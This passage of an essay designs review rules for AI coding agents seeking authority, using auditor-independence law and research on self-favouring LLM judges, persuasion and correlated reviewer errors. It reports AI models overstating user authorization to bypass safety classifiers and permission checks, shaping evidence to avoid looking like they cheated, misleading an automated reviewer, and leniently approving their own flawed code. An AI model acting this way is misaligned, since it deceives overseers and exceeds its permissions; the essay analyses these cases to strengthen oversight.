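The developer can remove much of this particular bias by copying the patch into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. This takes only slightly more computing than a follow-up question, which can reuse work from the existing conversation. Using a second copy of the agent, as in the earlier example, is therefore less bad than it looked. However, the experiments used short, simple tasks, and the researchers don't know what happens to the bias over a long session in which an agent makes hundreds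 of connected decisions.

### Tests that only name the author

Anthropic uses Claude models to judge transcripts in the automated tests that appear in its system cards, so if Claude models are lenient toward each other, the published safety results will look too good. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports the commentator Peter Wildeford's complaint that Claude models, including Opus 4.6 itself, did much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6.

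In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a test for this. Staff generated transcripts with a small, weaker model, which in some cases did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. They asked other models to score how safely the weaker model had behaved. They told the graders either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another leading model had, and compared the scores.

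Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favored transcripts labeled as Claude's, especially when reminded that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favored them in three of four test variants. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was under 0.1 points, which Anthropic could not distinguish from zero.

These results are reassuring only about the effect of labels. Anthropic used transcripts that none of the graders had written, so that they couldn't recognize their own work. This isolated the label's effect but removed the condition under which Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias, so a model could pass Anthropic's test and still approve its own broken patch at the end of a session. Khullar and colleagues also tested labels, and found that a given model's average ratings of an insecure patch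 usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt said the patch was the model's own, said another model had written it, or didn't mention who wrote it.

The test fits Anthropic's own use of graders better, because a grader there reads a finished transcript in a new conversation. Even so, the test leaves out one possible source of favoritism, since the transcripts in the real assessments come from Claude models and a grader might recognize their style without a label.

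Another study found a larger effect from labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 and then rated the selections. Nobody wrote any new text, so the judges had no writing style to recognize. The researchers labeled each selection as either the judge's "own selection" or the work of "another language model," sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by an average of about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and it hardly mattered who had actually made the selection.

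These seemingly contradictory numbers are fairly close once the scales are comparable. The shift Chae and colleagues found is about 7% of the available range. Half a point out of ten is 5%, and Anthropic's 0.2 points is 2%. Story ingredients are also a matter of taste, so a label has more room to affect judgments of them than judgments of a security flaw. A developer might as well remove authorship labels before a review, since that takes almost no effort, but removing them won't do much about the larger swings Khullar and colleagues found.

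### Whether models prefer their own work when nobody names the author

A model may also favor its own outputs without any cue from a label or an earlier turn. Researchers call this self-preference and disagree about how much of it is real. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements did not separate bias from differences in quality. A strong model may always prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's because they are better.

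Chae and colleagues found this problem in the part of their study without labels. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference fell to nearly zero. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones.

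Other recent studies still find a bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. Even judges whose answers were among the weakest did this, so answer quality can't fully explain the gap. The comparison slightly overstates the bias, because the other judges also moved their own answers up, which pushed everyone else's down.

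*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether judges become fairer when they score an answer against specific criteria. Some self-preference remained, and it was stronger for answers the judge recognized as its own. On a coding benchmark, the figure for recognized answers was 1.88, where 1 would mean no self-preference. Familiar wording did not fully explain the bias, since the coding figure was still 1.48 among the outputs a judge would have found most predictable.

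The disagreement probably stems partly from the task. The story ingredients carried no trace of a model's writing, while medical answers and code do, and recognition seems to matter. A model reviewing the merge decision would be reading code, so the developer should expect some self-preference, perhaps modest, from a copy of the agent, even in a fresh conversation without labels. Hiding who wrote the code won't fix that, but using a different model might. That model should probably come from another developer, since Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues in which models also favored the outputs of related models. Whether a different model would also make different mistakes is a separate question.

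A bias of this size matters mainly in close cases. A slightly generous reviewer will still reach the right conclusion if the agent's record is clearly good or terrible, but could reach the wrong one if the failure rate is just above the developer's limit.

### Payment, attachment and a goal of gaining authority

A reviewer might lean toward approval because someone is paying for it, because the reviewer produced the work, or because approval would give the reviewer more power. These sources of bias call for different rules, and the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

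The audit rules deal mostly with payment, which an AI model doesn't receive. But if a developer's staff reward a reviewing model during training for approving things, the model could acquire something like a paid auditor's bias. A ban on fees wouldn't prevent this, so a rule for AI would have to cover who trains and instructs the reviewer.

Attachment to one's own work is the best-documented conflict of interest in AI systems. The audit rules partly address it by barring auditors from auditing their own work. The measurements by Khullar and colleagues are enough to justify a similar rule for coding agents, that no model may approve work in the same conversation that produced it. This rule is easy to adopt, and a developer can check compliance from the logs. The case for requiring a different model is weaker, because the size of models' preference for their own output is still disputed.

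A goal of gaining authority is the most alarming possibility and has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's monitoring has found behavior that resembles the pursuit of such a goal. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. As with Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was only trying to finish the user's task.

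An agent that exaggerates its permissions to finish a task could also exaggerate its reliability if the approval step is in the way. In a test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw a model adjust its evidence to suit a possible reviewer. The task was to make predictions from data, and the model had used administrator access to find the correct answers. It considered submitting nearly perfect predictions, noted in its reasoning that they would look suspicious, and chose a less accurate set that was still unfairly good. It had no authority to gain by this and was only trying to avoid appearing to have cheated.

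Leniency alone doesn't show that a model has a hidden goal. Researchers have worried that advanced models might cover for one another by deliberately reporting harmful actions as safe. Khullar and colleagues point out that their results look similar from the outside but come from models that were very unlikely to be scheming. A developer that catches its agent approving its own bad patches therefore hasn't shown that the agent is seeking power. It also can't assume that an agent without hidden goals will judge its own work fairly.

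The audit rules offer little help in measuring how much a conflict of interest biases a review, because an auditor gains no authority over a company by approving its accounts. An agent that wanted more authority would be more like the managers of an audited company, and auditors check managers' claims without trying to measure how sincere the managers are.

None of the experiments described here asked a model to advise on its own permissions, so none directly measures the bias that a ban on such advice would be meant to prevent. A developer could run that test with the incident file from the merge decision. The developer would label the decision in the file as concerning the agent reading it in half of the trials and a different agent in the other half. Separately, the developer would vary whether the agent had produced the work in the same conversation. Engineers who didn't know which version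 they had could supply a benchmark, as the professors did for E-Settle.

If the agent recommended approval too readily only after doing the work itself, a new conversation would probably solve the problem. If it did so whenever the authority would be its own, even for work it had never seen, the developer would have a much better reason to keep it from giving advice. A finding of no bias would be harder to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In the prediction task, Mythos Preview concluded from a comment in the task's code that it was in an evaluation.

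## Deciding which advice to forbid and which information to require

A developer who needs a rule now must write it before anyone has measured how agents advise on their own permissions. Congress also lacked conclusive evidence about consulting by auditors when it wrote section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The section lists the services an auditor may not sell to a company it audits and leaves decisions about other services to the company's audit committee. Most of the list forbids auditors to do certain work for a client, and only a small part forbids advice, so it needs a close reading before anyone copies it for AI.

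### The nine categories in section 201

The act lists eight kinds of prohibited service and a ninth category for any other service the PCAOB decides to bar. *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, the SEC release that put the list into effect in 2003, relies on three of the four principles from 2000: an auditor shouldn't act as management, audit its own work or be the client's advocate.

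| Barred service | Main reason | What the auditor may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and preparing financial statements | The auditor would check its own records, and might keep quiet about an error to protect the bookkeeping contract | Work whose results the audit won't cover |
| Designing or installing financial information systems | If the system produces wrong figures, the auditor has to report on its own firm's work | Assess the system's controls and recommend improvements |
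| Valuations, and opinions on whether the price in a deal is fair | The auditor would later review its own assumptions | Have its own specialist check someone else's valuation |
| Actuarial services, such as estimating an insurer's future claims | The auditor would check its own estimates | Explain the methods and assumptions to the client |
| Running the company's internal audit | The auditor would become part of the controls it relies on | One-off evaluations of particular items |
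| Management functions and human resources | The auditor would make the company's decisions, or have a stake in the people it picked | Recommend better controls |
| Brokerage, investment advice and investment banking | The auditor would have an interest in the value of the client's securities or portfolio | No listed exception |
| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | The auditor would be arguing the client's case | Investigate facts for the audit committee, and testify about its own work |
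| Anything else the PCAOB bars | Congress couldn't foresee every problem | Depends on the PCAOB's rule |

The first five bans allow a firm to provide the service if it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't be subject to audit procedures. The SEC had first proposed to ban some of these services only where the audit was reasonably likely to cover the results. It reversed the presumption, so a firm now has to justify the exception. A rule for AI could likewise presume that any test or logging tool an agent has modified will feed into the evidence, unless someone can show that it won't.

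Auditors may still give a good deal of advice. An auditor who notices that a company's inventory controls are weak can recommend better ones, and can even advise the outside contractor building them, but can't design or install them. The SEC reasoned that design involves making decisions for the company, while assessing controls and suggesting improvements is a normal part of an audit.

The closest parallel to recommending an authorization is the human resources rule that an auditor may not advise a client to hire a specific candidate for a specific job. According to the SEC, the auditor would then have an interest in that person's success and might be reluctant to point out later failures, since this would mean admitting that the recommendation was bad. A reviewer who had recommended letting the coding agent merge its own changes would be in the same position when reviewing the first serious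 outage the agent caused.

An auditor may provide any service outside the nine categories if the audit committee approves it in advance. The most important of these services is tax work. The SEC's better argument for allowing it was that the Internal Revenue Service can audit any tax return, so somebody with separate powers may check what the auditor did. It also argued that accounting firms had always done tax work for audit clients, which is a weak reason. The auditor still may not represent the client in a tax court. The SEC also told audit committees to examine closely any transaction that the auditor had suggested and that might have no purpose except avoiding tax.

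### A list for the merge decision

The table below applies the same approach to the coding agent that might receive permission to merge its own changes. "The agent" includes other copies of the same model.

| Task | Status for the agent | Who does it instead, or what the agent must disclose | Nearest audit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending the authorization | Barred | The team that runs the agent may recommend it | An auditor may not recommend a candidate for a job |
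| Drafting the case for it | Barred | The team writes its own memo | An auditor may not serve as the client's expert advocate |
| Designing or repairing the tests used in the review | Barred | The reviewer | Managers may not pressure an auditor to limit its procedures |
| Reporting faults in those tests | Allowed with disclosure | Which of its own results a repair would change | An auditor may recommend better controls |
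| Choosing the evidence | Barred | The reviewer, from the complete logs | Auditors pick their own samples |
| Summarizing results | Allowed with disclosure | That the agent wrote the summary, and how it treated every incident | Managers may not mislead by omission |
| Suggesting ways to reduce bad merges | Allowed with disclosure | That the idea came from the agent | An auditor may recommend better controls |
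| Handing over logs and known failures | Required | | Managers owe the auditor full disclosure |
| Answering the reviewer's questions about its work | Required | | Managers owe the auditor full disclosure |

The bans on the agent recommending the authorization or drafting the case for it are based on rules for auditors. The agent, however, is in the position of the audited company, so the bans need a separate justification. The best one comes from research on how persuasive AI systems are, discussed below.

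The bar on designing tests covers only the tests that the reviewer relies on. The agent can still write ordinary tests for its own code, just as a company designs its own accounting controls. The reviewer may look at those tests but shouldn't count a pass as independent evidence. Under this rule, Anthropic couldn't have used Opus 4.6 to repair the infrastructure for evaluating Opus 4.6, although the model could have reported to staff what was broken.

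The history of the audit rules is a reason not to add more rows. In 2020 the SEC relaxed some of its independence rules. According to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Rules* (2020), the SEC had found that certain relationships and services technically broke the rules without necessarily affecting the auditor's judgment, and that audit committees could spend a lot of time reviewing them. A developer's reviewers have even less time. If they have to record every comment the agent makes on a test, they'll probably soon stop reading the records.

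### What the agent has to tell the reviewer

Excluding an AI system entirely would be the simplest way to keep it from influencing a decision about its own authority, but no audit rule excludes a company from its own audit in that way. The SEC wrote in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), the release that implements section 303, that the rules are meant to ensure that managers make "open and full disclosures" to the auditor and discuss matters honestly with the auditor. An auditor who couldn't question the company's managers would have trouble finding out why an entry in the accounts exists.

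A rule for AI therefore needs to separate advice from testimony, which here means factual information that the system under review gives about itself. The ban on expert services shows how to draw the line. Suppose an audit committee asks the auditor to investigate suspicious inventory figures, and a lawsuit follows. The SEC lets the auditor testify about the work it did and explain its conclusions, but forbids it to take on new work to help the company's lawyers win. The distinction depends on whether the auditor is reporting its work or helping a side, since it knows the same things in both situations.

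In the merge decision, the agent testifies when it reports that it raised a time limit on a database query because a test kept failing. It advocates for itself if it adds that the resulting outage shouldn't count against it. The claim that the change merely exposed an old fault in the database falls between the two. It is a factual claim and may be correct, but it is also the agent's best defense. The reviewer should hear it and then check it against the database's logs, as an auditor would check a manager's explanation for a missing payment.

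The rule under section 303 applies to anyone who "knew or should have known" that their conduct could make the accounts materially misleading. Congress's wording was narrower, covering only conduct "for the purpose of" making them misleading, and some commenters objected that the SEC was replacing a fraud standard with a negligence standard. The lower standard suits AI well because a reviewer can't easily establish what an agent intended. It is much easier to judge whether the people running the agent should have noticed that its report was misleading.

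Those people are also the ones a rule can punish. The SEC's rule covers anyone acting under the direction of an officer or director. The SEC interprets "direction" broadly, so the rule can cover customers and lawyers who give an auditor false information at a manager's request. A developer could similarly make the team that runs the agent responsible for what the agent tells the reviewer. The SEC said it didn't intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes, or people who "actively debate accounting or auditing issues." The team should have the same protection, or it will instruct the agent to say as little as possible.

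### Cases where the line is hard to draw

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose engineers have merged 400 of the agent's changes, and the agent reports that three of them caused outages but omits another nine that staff reversed before any customer noticed. The reader will think that 0.75% of the changes were bad. The figure relevant to the decision is 3%, which includes the nine changes that would have done damage if people hadn't been watching.

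In auditing, the SEC's Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers from omitting material facts when the omission would make their statements to an accountant misleading. A more mechanical rule would work better for an AI agent, since people can disagree about what is "material". The agent's summary should assign every incident in the log to a category, and the category counts should add up to the total number of incidents. The reviewer can check the total in a minute and then read a few incidents from each category, including the one labeled harmless.

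Too much information can also hide a failure. Commenters on section 303 asked the SEC to add undue time pressure and late delivery of information to its examples of improper influence, and the SEC agreed that either could qualify in the right circumstances. An agent can deliver a thousand accurate pages just one hour before the meeting. Section 2 described a model that planned to bury reports of its own failures under clean output. Setting a fixed deadline, and postponing the decision if new material arrives after it, would solve most of this problem.

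Warnings are harder to handle, because a ban on recommendations might stop an agent that has noticed it often breaks database migrations (changes to how stored data is organized) from advising the developer to refuse the authorization. If the rule made an exception for negative advice, everyone would read silence as approval. It's better to ask the agent the same factual questions before every decision, including which kinds of change it handles badly, and to require an answer each time. The agent then gives its warning as testimony, and if it reports no weaknesses, the reviewer can test that claim.

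Forecasts combine fact and opinion too. The agent may be the only party able to estimate how often it would fail on a type of change it has rarely made. In its discussion of valuations, the SEC reported a concern that an accountant who has prepared a projection may later be unable to evaluate it skeptically. The agent could therefore make a forecast, as long as someone records it before the tests run and someone else compares it with the results.

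### Whether the ban on consulting improved audits

Nobody has cleanly measured the effect of section 201. It took effect for all US public companies at about the same time, together with new audit committees and a new inspector, so there was no comparable group of companies without the ban. Most of the debate is about whether auditors who sold more consulting did worse audits before the ban.

The best-known evidence that they did comes from Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*. They used the fee figures that companies had to publish from early 2001 and looked for signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One sign is a profit that just meets or slightly beats analysts' forecasts. Another is large discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment, such as an estimate of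 how many customers won't pay. Both were more common at companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services, but those companies were not more likely to reach other earnings targets.

The study also found the opposite pattern for audit fees, with higher fees accompanying fewer signs of adjusted profits. If auditors were simply afraid of losing money, a large audit fee should have been as harmful as a large consulting fee. Perhaps a higher audit fee also pays for more hours of checking. Either way, the finding makes Enron's $25 million audit fee a little less worrying, and it suggests that the type of work an auditor is paid for matters as well as the amount.

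These are correlations, and the signs are indirect. A fast-growing company may buy a lot of consulting and also have accounts that need many estimates, even if its auditor is unbiased. A more direct sign of a bad audit is a company's later correction of its published accounts. But when the SEC was considering auditors' tax work, a commenter submitted research in which companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had substantially fewer corrections. Tax work may improve audits, or auditors who do a lot of it may be less likely to insist on a correction.

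The ban's most prominent critic is the Yale law professor Roberta Romano. Her paper *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) lists the restriction on non-audit services among four provisions that she thought Congress had adopted without good support from research. A shorter version for general readers, *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), says the act may have met a political need but would "do little to protect investors."

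Economists Incorporated's *Auditor Independence* disputes statistics used by critics of auditors' consulting. Some studies measured how share prices reacted to news about this consulting, and assumed that it could only harm an audit or leave it unchanged. If consulting harms some audits and improves others, the average effect may be close to zero. A drafter who bans a whole category of advice because it is sometimes dangerous should expect to lose some good advice too.

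The audit studies therefore only weakly support a broad ban for AI. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower rule against reviewing one's own work, because Khullar and colleagues directly measured models' leniency toward their own code.

### The cost of losing the best-informed adviser

The opponents' old claim that consulting makes auditors better informed is plausible. An auditor who has helped install a warehouse system knows where its stock counts go wrong. Economists call this effect a knowledge spillover, or an economy of scope.

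This objection is stronger for AI. A company that can't hire its auditor as a consultant can hire another accounting firm that knows roughly as much about consulting. But a developer may have nobody who knows the coding agent's work as well as the agent does, and AI systems may now give better advice on some technical questions than the available people.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested something close to this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce bad behavior in other models, mostly small ones. The ten kinds of behavior included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then kept trying for up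 to two days.

The researchers also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviors, with up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

The comparison favors the agents in several ways, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. All ten behaviors also already had public tests, so the study doesn't show that an AI system would give good advice where success is hard to measure,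 as it often is when deciding how much authority to give an agent.

Still, barring AI systems from all safety advice could mean losing a lot of useful advice. The list above avoids most of that loss because it lets the coding agent suggest ways to reduce bad merges and bars it only from arguing that it should get the authority. Auditors work under a similar distinction when they recommend better controls.

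Chen and colleagues' setup also shows how to use an agent's ideas without letting it judge them. The agents knew which tests would score their methods but never saw the questions. They didn't know about one further test. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any results, and couldn't change the description afterwards. A developer could likewise ask the coding agent for a plan to prevent outages, record the plan, and have the security engineer measure whether it worked.

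The precautions were necessary, since the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). The true rate may be higher because this figure includes only what their monitoring caught, but none of the methods they reported as best came from cheating. In most of the confirmed cases, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved proposals. One agent wanted to use training data that resembled a forbidden test and noted in its reasoning that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. That agent had no authority to gain, but it still chose its words to get its proposal approved.

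### Why advocacy deserves its own bar

Letting the agent write the memo could do harm even if the reviewer has the full logs and the agent's answers. A company's managers also make their case to an auditor, but the auditor is trained to resist it. A person reading an AI system's argument may be at more of a disadvantage than that auditor.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the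 debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. After studying and practicing against the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote almost 300 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted the models to messages of human length at human speed, the number of claims dropped to about 12 and the advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

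Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate information they heard was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The sums are tiny, but they show that the effect extends beyond survey opinions to what people do with their money.

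A head of engineering is not much like these participants, who were discussing public policy with a stranger. The head of engineering has colleagues to ask and logs to consult. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who already knew more about the topic, though it only shrank from 7.0 to 5.4 points. Among people the researchers could reach again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is less reassuring for an authorization, because someone may approve it the same afternoon and nobody may revisit it for a year.

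The researchers had also told the models to be persuasive. An agent asked only for an incident list has no such instruction, but one asked to draft the case for its own authorization does. This is the best argument for barring that task in particular. The bar also does little harm, because the agent still has to give its facts to the reviewer, and the team that wants the authorization can make the argument itself. This will take the team some time, and the argument may be less eloquent.

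The ban applies whether or not the agent wants more authority. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it, but a perfectly obedient agent that writes a one-sided memo on request would create the same problem for the reader.

### Disclosure and caps as milder remedies

Some developers will consider a bar excessive, or won't have anyone else to write the memo. Auditing offers two weaker remedies.

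One option is to require disclosure. The SEC required companies to report consulting fees long before Enron, dropped the requirement in 1982, and restored it in 2000. The MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that companies with unexpectedly large non-audit fees tended to do worse on the stock market than similar companies on the day they published their fees. Frankel and colleagues called this only "modest evidence" that investors were worried about the quality of those audits.

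Moore, Bazerman and Loewenstein's warning that disclosure could make an auditor more biased also applies to advisers in general. An adviser who has admitted to a conflict may feel free to push harder, while the listener doesn't know how much to discount the advice. Labeling a memo as written by an AI system would at least leave readers with that same uncertainty. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Disclosure is more useful when it gives the reader something to check, such as a summary that accounts for all 400 changes, than when it only states that an AI wrote the memo.

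The other remedy is to cap what auditors earn from non-audit services. The European Union bars many of these services too, but it also limits fees for the permitted ones to 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron's audit fee had been $25 million in each of those years, Andersen could have sold it at most $17.5 million in other services, instead of $27 million. A cap reduces dependence on consulting income but does nothing to stop the auditor from reviewing its own work.

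The agent has no fees to cap, but a developer could cap the length of its argument. The persuasion experiments are most encouraging on this point, because the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters once it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. If the agent has to write the memo, the developer could limit it to two pages, require a link to the logs for every factual claim, and give the security engineer enough time to follow all the links. The agent could still fill the two pages with the facts that most favor it, so someone else should get two pages to argue the other side.

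## Choosing a reviewer that does not repeat the system's errors

Even with clear rules about what the agent may say, the developer needs a reviewer who notices the agent's mistakes. The audit rules screen out reviewers whose ties to a company give them a reason to overlook problems. An AI reviewer can pass that test and still be of little use, because two models with no commercial connection may have learned the same wrong idea from the same public code.

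Software engineers first found this problem in programs written by people. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defense program without talking to each other, and tested every version on a million cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than chance predicted, although no programmer had a stake in anyone else's work. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents built on models from several companies (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). At least two of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

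A common-cause miss is an error that two reviewers both overlook because they share a component or a blind spot. Conflict-of-interest rules can't prevent it, because the reviewers may have no conflict.

### Calculating what another reviewer adds

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a way to estimate the damage when a reviewer repeats the system's errors. The method starts with the chance that the agent and its reviewer both miss a fault. The agent's miss rate is pA, the reviewer's is pB, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, which ranges from 0 if the misses are unrelated to 1 if the two always miss the same faults.

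Chance that both miss = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

If the agent's and the reviewer's errors are unrelated, the share of faults that both miss is the product of their miss rates. Positive correlation between their errors adds to that share. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. Both then miss 1% of faults if their errors are uncorrelated and 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the reviewer catches none of the faults the agent missed. Each 0.1 increase in correlation lets through another 0.9% of all faults.

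A developer might try to fix this by adding reviewers. For n reviewers who are all equally correlated with one another, the number of independent opinions they are worth is

Effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 between reviewers. (Kohli measured 0.39, which gives 2.18 votes, so the difference comes mostly from rounding 2.18 to two.) At 0.44, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes.

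Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how many faults a large panel would let through by borrowing the "beta factor" from safety engineering. This is the share of failures that have a common cause, such as a power cut that stops both a pump and its backup. They assume that 90% of the misses by a reviewer from the agent's own model family are common-cause. With a 10% miss rate, 9% of all faults then get past the agent and every reviewer from its family, however many the developer uses. The first such reviewer catches most of the faults that the family can catch, and the hundredth adds practically nothing. Two independent reviewers with the same miss rate would let through only 1%.

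Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs and didn't measure them on audits. After another researcher, Taiko Toeda, replicated their calculations, they also acknowledged that both the 9% and the 1% favor their argument. The 9% is the highest floor consistent with the assumed correlation. It assumes that some faults defeat every related reviewer, but perhaps those faults are only very hard, and a large enough panel would eventually find them. When the two explanations are fitted to the same correlation of 0.44, a panel of nine misses 4.6% of faults under the first and 0.9% under the second. Results from pairs of reviewers can't show which explanation is right, so a developer would have to test at least three reviewers on the same faults. The 1% is an ideal figure, and in their own model, adding one reviewer from another developer still leaves 4.9% of faults undetected.

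### How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

Choosing a reviewer model from a different developer reduces shared errors, but much less than the separate ownership suggests, according to measurements from 2025 and 2026. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. After adjustment for accuracy, having the same developer added only about two percentage points to this agreement.

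More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers and designs differed. This makes it hard to choose a reviewer, because the models good enough to follow the agent's work are also the most likely to share its mistakes.

Kohli had nine AI models judge whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer slightly reduced the effective number of independent votes, from 2.18 to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Panels of people provided about twice as many independent votes as the panel of models.

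Using a judge from a different developer made a larger difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a panel of 21 AI judges for product data in online shopping. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The gap may be larger because the panel included the same models with different prompts. The whole panel was still worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

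The decision to authorize an AI system rests partly on a prediction of how it will behave. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. If models from three companies all predict that the coding agent will cause few outages, the developer learns little more than it would from one.

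None of these tasks is code review, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ there. The closest evidence comes from running several model-written programs side by side and taking the majority answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved about 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were unrelated, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

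Correlated errors are a reason to expect less from a second model, but a partial improvement can still be worth having. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in groups of three, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

### Grading a review arrangement

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the yes-or-no test of independence with three grades, each from 0 to 3. The grades cover who controls the reviewer, what technology the reviewer shares with the system under review, and who could have altered the evidence.

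| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | What the reviewer shares with the system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system itself, or the people who run it | The same model, instructions and tools | The system, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The company that keeps the logs |
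| 2 | A separate organization that the reviewed company pays | At most a cloud provider | Only someone who falsifies a record before it is signed and an outsider has witnessed it |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the reviewer | No AI component, and separate access to the data | Only someone who defeats secure hardware that certifies which program produced the record |

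The whole review receives the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved approval needs only one weak point. A captured reviewer will approve what it should reject, a reviewer with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and a falsified log can mislead even an excellent reviewer. If the developer won't disclose which models are involved, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1.

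The rubric gives these results for three ways of reviewing the merge decision:

| Arrangement | Control | Shared technology | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's team has a second copy of the agent review the agent's own summary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer hires an outside firm, which runs the agent's model on the developer's ordinary logs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The security engineer uses another developer's model and tools on signed logs that an outsider has witnessed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

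The outside firm might well satisfy audit law, but it scores no higher overall than the agent reviewing itself. Its evidence grade falls to 0 if the agent can edit the logs, as it could with administrator access to the server that stores them. The engineer gets only a 1 for control because she works for the developer, and being in another department doesn't raise that score.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that, under their assumptions, an outside firm using the same model family as the system would catch and report 8.9% of the faults that the system had missed, for the kinds of fault it handled worst. An internal team with different technology and the strongest evidence would catch and report 51.6%. They warn against treating these figures as expected detection rates, but the comparison still gives a developer reason to ask whose model an outside firm will use before hiring it.

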